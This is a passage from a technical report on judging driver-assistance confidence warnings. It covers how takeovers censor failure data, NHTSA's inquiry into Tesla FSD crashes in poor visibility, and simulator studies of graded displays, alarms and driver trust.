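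Censoring can make an accurate risk score look very inaccurate. If a car correctly reports a 10% risk of failure at each of 1,000 moments, 100 of them would end in failure without intervention. Drivers might take over in 95 of those 100 and, to be safe, in 45 of the other 900. The car would then drive on in the remaining 860 and fail in five.

Counting only uninterrupted driving gives a failure rate of 5/860, or 0.6%, which would suggest that the score overstates the risk 17-fold. Counting every takeover as a failure gives (5 + 140)/1,000, or 14.5%, which would suggest that the score understates the risk. The recordings alone show only that the true rate is between 0.5% and 14.5%.

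The range is much wider for real failures, because at BATON's rate there are about 1,100 takeovers for every failure in the 100-hour example. In ADAS-TO, 38% of takeovers remained after turns, stops and lane changes were removed. The same share here would still leave about four takeovers an hour to explain.

Standard methods for censored data assume that the cases that drop out of the record resemble those that remain. Wang and Zhou make this assumption when the vehicle ahead disappears from the record before a conflict ends, and they acknowledge that it may be wrong. For takeovers it is almost certainly wrong, because drivers tend to intervene when they see danger.

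A developer can keep the driving software running after the driver takes over and record what it would have done. But this is an open-loop test, in which the software's decisions don't affect the car, so it has all the weaknesses of testing on recorded driving. Rebuilding the scene in a simulator lets those decisions take effect, but the developer then has to guess how the road and the other drivers would have behaved.

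### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crashes are failures that neither the system nor the driver prevented. The most relevant investigation is EA26002, NHTSA's inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system performs in poor visibility. In mid-2021, when Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, it introduced the software meant to detect such conditions.

NHTSA's description of the problem has become more specific. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Its successor, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes a failure to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver.

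The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes with the same pattern of missing or last-moment alerts. In each of these, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, which resembles the 97 cases that Wang and Zhou found on video. NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. It might not have prevented those three, since an earlier alert would help only if the driver responded. With so few crashes, three out of nine is compatible with a true share of affected crashes anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

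Tesla also said publicly in April 2025 that its new way of processing camera signals, called direct photon counting, eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA records that statement. As of March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the detection update or which cars had it. The agency's concern covers both the original and updated versions.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks for much of what an outsider would need to test a confidence score. It requests the confidence value that triggers each alert, and the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the system. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction that comes into view, and how much time passes between recognition and the alert, and between recognition and disengagement. The agency also asks about a 2024 change in which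 Tesla turned the *FSD Degraded* alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The investigation was still open then, and Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. It is unclear whether its answers have resolved any of these questions.

The nine crashes show that the system can fail to warn in conditions that drivers meet often, but not how often it fails. Suppose poor visibility endangers 1,000 drives in each of two fleets. In the first, the car gives a timely alert in 990 drives and every alerted driver takes over safely, but nine of the other ten drives end in a crash. In the second, the car gives a timely alert in only ten drives, but nearly all the other drivers notice the poor visibility themselves and take over, and again nine crash. The recall is 99% in the first fleet and 1% in the second, yet investigators receive nine reports of crashes without a timely warning from each. As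 with the simulated planner that avoided the dangers it detected, the sample leaves out the successes.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Even a well-publicised crash may reveal little about the system's confidence. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash for which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but redacted information from its report. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cars that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla also redacted why they were stationary. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars detected a problem or warned their drivers.

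Not every crash with an assistance system is a failure of that system. In Texas, a Tesla ran into a family's home and killed a woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports. An evaluation of a monitor that predicts failures of the driving system should not count that crash as a miss.

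NHTSA has also asked Tesla for the monthly mileage of its cars in each driving mode since July 2024. Combined with counts of alerts, the mileage would allow the first estimate of how often the alert comes on in ordinary driving. Recall, the share of drives with poor camera visibility in which the alert comes on, would be harder to establish, because someone would have to identify the drives in which visibility was poor and no alert came.

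## Experiments with drivers who are shown the car's confidence

A timely alert prevents a crash only if the driver responds well to it. Researchers have studied this mostly in driving simulators, where they can cause a failure at a chosen moment and compare drivers who have a confidence display with drivers who don't. Because the researchers usually decide in advance what the display will show, these experiments can show that an accurate signal would help drivers, but not that a car can produce one.

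### Bars, a face and a heartbeat

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers seven bars that emptied as changing weather made a simulated car less able to drive itself. According to *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), showed drivers a face with an uncertain expression in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers who had this display kept a longer time to collision than drivers without it. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, points out that the face also appeared when nothing then went wrong. The drivers therefore experienced something like false alarms, which is unusual in this research.

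Kunze and colleagues tested 34 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car on a foggy motorway. All of them searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove. One group also saw a beating heart on a display, and its rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The car failed once, after the rate had been at 140 beats a minute for 40 seconds. It asked the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

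Drivers who were shown the heartbeat began to act after 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.4 in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their minimum time to collision was longer, averaging 2.8 seconds compared with 1.6, and they swerved less sharply. They had also looked at the road more as the fog thickened, and they answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly.

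The displayed heart rate depended only on visibility, and both groups could see the fog, but only the group with the display trusted the car less as visibility fell. This is encouraging because a car could run such a display by measuring visibility, without having to predict failures. On real roads, though, most fog would pass without a failure, and drivers might learn to ignore the heartbeat. Drivers with the display also reported more effort, and they found fewer targets on the tablet even in clear air.

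In *Does a Confidence Level for Automated Driving Time Estimations Improve the Subjective Evaluation...*, Hecht and colleagues (2020) tested 32 people who watched videos or played games in a simulated Level 3 car. A countdown showed the minutes until the next takeover, and in one of two drives a symbol like a phone's signal bars showed how reliable the countdown was. The researchers set both the symbol and the jumps in the countdown in advance. The symbol had no significant effect on acceptance, trust, usability or frustration, and most participants preferred the display without it.

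This is weak evidence about warnings of failure, because the symbol concerned only the timing of planned takeovers. The car also gave spoken or written notice 28, 14 and 7 seconds before each takeover, whatever the symbol showed. A small pilot test by Hecht and colleagues is more relevant. They showed five people a seven-step vertical bar without explaining it, and four thought it showed the time remaining. Kunze and Hopkins both taught their drivers how to read the display first.

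### Graded displays and single alarms

If a warning light gives 600 false alarms for every failure, drivers will probably stop responding to it. In the 1980s, Sorkin and colleagues proposed an alternative called the *likelihood alarm*, which gives different signals for different chances that something is wrong. It is meant to let people act at once on the strongest signal and only glance at the weaker ones. Wiczorek and Manzey later compared likelihood alarms with alarms that are only on or off.

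In 200 hours, the monitor in the earlier 100-hour example gives about 1,200 false alarms and catches about two failures. Suppose the driver sees a red signal for one of the failures and 100 of the false alarms, and an amber signal for the rest. A red signal is then right about once in 100 times, and an amber one about once in 1,100. The driver can use this difference only if the underlying score can separate the two groups.

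Hopkins compared a graded display with a single alarm in a simulator, with 36 drivers who had never used lane keeping or adaptive cruise control. Nineteen received a takeover request, an icon with a beep, six seconds before each failure. The other 17 saw Helldin and colleagues' seven bars, which began to fall step by step 26 seconds before the failure. At six seconds, the bars turned orange and the same beep sounded. Some failures happened at intersections, where drivers had learned to expect them, and others happened on straight road with no visible cause.

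| | Takeover request | Seven bars |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel, intersections | 3.3 s before failure | 5.0 s before |
| Hands on the wheel, no visible cause | 4.2 s before | 5.3 s before |
| Takeover, intersections | 0.7 s before | 3.0 s before |
| Takeover, no visible cause | 0.6 s before | 2.7 s before |
| Drivers who took over before the failure, intersections | 37% | 94% |
| Drivers who took over before the failure, no visible cause | 41% | 82% |

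After adjusting for how each group drove without a display, Hopkins found that the bars led drivers to take over 1.8 seconds earlier at intersections and 2.2 seconds earlier elsewhere. Drivers also steered more steadily with the bars at intersections, but not clearly so where the failure had no visible cause.

The bars gave 20 seconds more notice and also showed more levels, so the experiment can't show which helped. A simple light that came on 26 seconds before the failure might have worked as well. Many drivers also seem to have used the bars much like an alarm, since drivers on average put their hands on the wheel about a second after the beep and took over about two seconds later. The falling bars seem to have prepared them for the beep, which they still relied on.

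Both signals were perfect, in that the bars fell before every failure and at no other time. Hopkins names this as a limitation. The bars gave 26 seconds' notice even of failures that had no visible cause, while the monitors tested in simulators give a few seconds' warning at best and also raise false alarms.

*Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019) compared showing drivers uncertain information with withholding it. Drivers steered a simulated car themselves and wore a belt that vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching. In rain or in a tunnel, the simulated sensors could not identify the lane of a vehicle more than 33 metres away. One version of the belt did not vibrate until the lane was certain, while the other swept the vibration back and forth across the possible lanes.

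In the foggy tunnel, vehicles closed in at about 40 km/h, so waiting until the system was certain cut the warning time from nine seconds to about three. Driessen found that drivers performed better with the uncertain signal. This supports showing an uncertain warning instead of suppressing it, but the experiment had only 14 drivers. The simulated sensors were also always right that a vehicle was there, so the sweeping vibration was never a false alarm.

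A car could also combine the two kinds of signal. *Feeling Uncertain* (2020), the journal version of Driessen's study, describes a later experiment in which Kunze and colleagues put a graded display at the edge of the driver's vision and added vibration only at the highest level of uncertainty. Compared with a display they had to look at directly, drivers reported a lower workload and took over control better.

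### Late and mistaken warnings

Few experiments have deliberately made the signal wrong. In *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave 36 drivers warnings at a simulated roundabout, with small timing errors for one group and large ones for the other. Trust rose over time in the first group and fell in the second. Large errors also made driving less safe. The warnings were about traffic rather than the car's own competence, but a late takeover request could plausibly do similar harm.

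In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 people 30 videos of takeover situations in which the system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Their reported trust quickly adjusted to the system's accuracy. Their behaviour also depended on whether they began with too much trust or too little.

With 600 false alarms for every failure, fewer than 0.2% of warnings are right, far below even 70%, and none of these experiments shows how drivers would respond to such unreliable warnings. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), drivers experienced missed obstacles or false takeover requests, but the drives lasted only about 15 minutes and the researchers had told the drivers that such errors could happen.

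Failures are also unrealistically frequent in these simulators. Hopkins' drivers met two in each six-minute drive, about 2,000 times the rate in the 100-hour example. Kunze and colleagues used one in 20 minutes, still 300 times that rate. They cite research showing that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rarer. An accurate warning might therefore help more on real roads than in a simulator, provided drivers still notice it. Hecht and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some participants did not notice a coloured reliability bar change.

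### Watching the road less

A display that nearly always shows confidence may encourage drivers to stop checking for themselves. The clearest evidence comes from *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, a study of 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. The drivers could do a task on a tablet whenever they liked. A third of them saw only whether the assistance was on. Another third also saw green bars showing how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the car would be unable to cope, and received a takeover request when the car could no longer cope. The simulator calculated the bars from exact distances, and the requests were 100% reliable.

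Each driver met eight traffic conflicts that an attentive person could see coming, such as a line of cars braking one after another behind a tractor. Drivers with the bars looked at the signs of a coming conflict later and for less of the time than drivers with the plain display, and spent more time looking at the tablet. Drivers with the bars did not intervene before the conflict began in any of their 128 conflicts. The odds of a driver at least preparing, for example by moving a foot towards the brake, were 3.8 times as high with the plain display as with the bars.

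The requests made up for some of this. Drivers with the bars kept a longer minimum gap to the vehicle ahead than drivers with the plain display when a conflict required them to act, but a shorter one when it didn't. The remaining third of the drivers had the same bars and requests plus a small map of the surrounding traffic, and they anticipated conflicts most often. Showing drivers what is developing on the road may therefore be safer than showing only whether the car can handle it.

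He and colleagues warn that real takeover requests would not be perfectly reliable. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *a* be the share of failures that drivers handle safely without a display, *b* the share they handle when a display warns them, and *c* the share they handle when it wrongly keeps showing *confident*. If the display's recall is *r*, it makes drivers safer when

*rb* + (1 − *r*)*c* > *a*, which gives *r* > (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*)

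Suppose drivers handle 80% of failures without a display, 95% when a display warns them, and 50% when it wrongly shows *confident*, because they are watching the road less. Even if it never raises a false alarm, the display must catch more than two-thirds of failures to be better than no display. If it catches 47%, the estimate for production lane displays, these drivers would handle only 71% of failures. If they kept watching the road as closely as before, they would still handle 80% of the failures the display missed, so catching any failures at all would help.

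He and colleagues' experiment can't supply a value for *c* because its requests never failed. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues studied failures that came without warning. They split 48 drivers into four groups of 12, and each driver experienced six failures. One group had no extra display. The second saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, the third saw the car's planned path, and the fourth saw both. The researchers scripted the displays so that at each failure the hazard had no box, the planned path ran into it, or both.

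The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Wang, Yan and colleagues did find an indirect effect. The displays raised drivers' awareness of the situation, and greater awareness was associated with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, so taking over successfully may have led them to give higher ratings.

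Drivers who saw the planned path also trusted the car more. They rated their trust 16 to 21 points higher than the group without a display did, even though they gave each rating just after the car had failed. The average rating across all drivers was 46. A display can thus make a car seem more trustworthy without making it more reliable. The boxes alone raised awareness but did not significantly raise trust.

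### Confidence from a real system

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) ran two online studies. In one, 238 people watched a recorded drive with predictions and planned manoeuvres from a working prototype. Across both studies, colour conveyed uncertainty best, and showing the planned path increased trust. But the viewers could not take over, so the studies can't show whether seeing the prototype's uncertainty would have helped anyone avoid a crash.

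A stronger test would show drivers in a simulator the output of a real monitor, including its misses and false alarms. At the rates in the 100-hour example, a driver would get two false alarms in a 20-minute drive, and only one drive in 300 would include a failure. Researchers could add a failure to every drive, but drivers would then get two false alarms per failure instead of 600, which would give them much more reason to trust the warning than they would have on the road.
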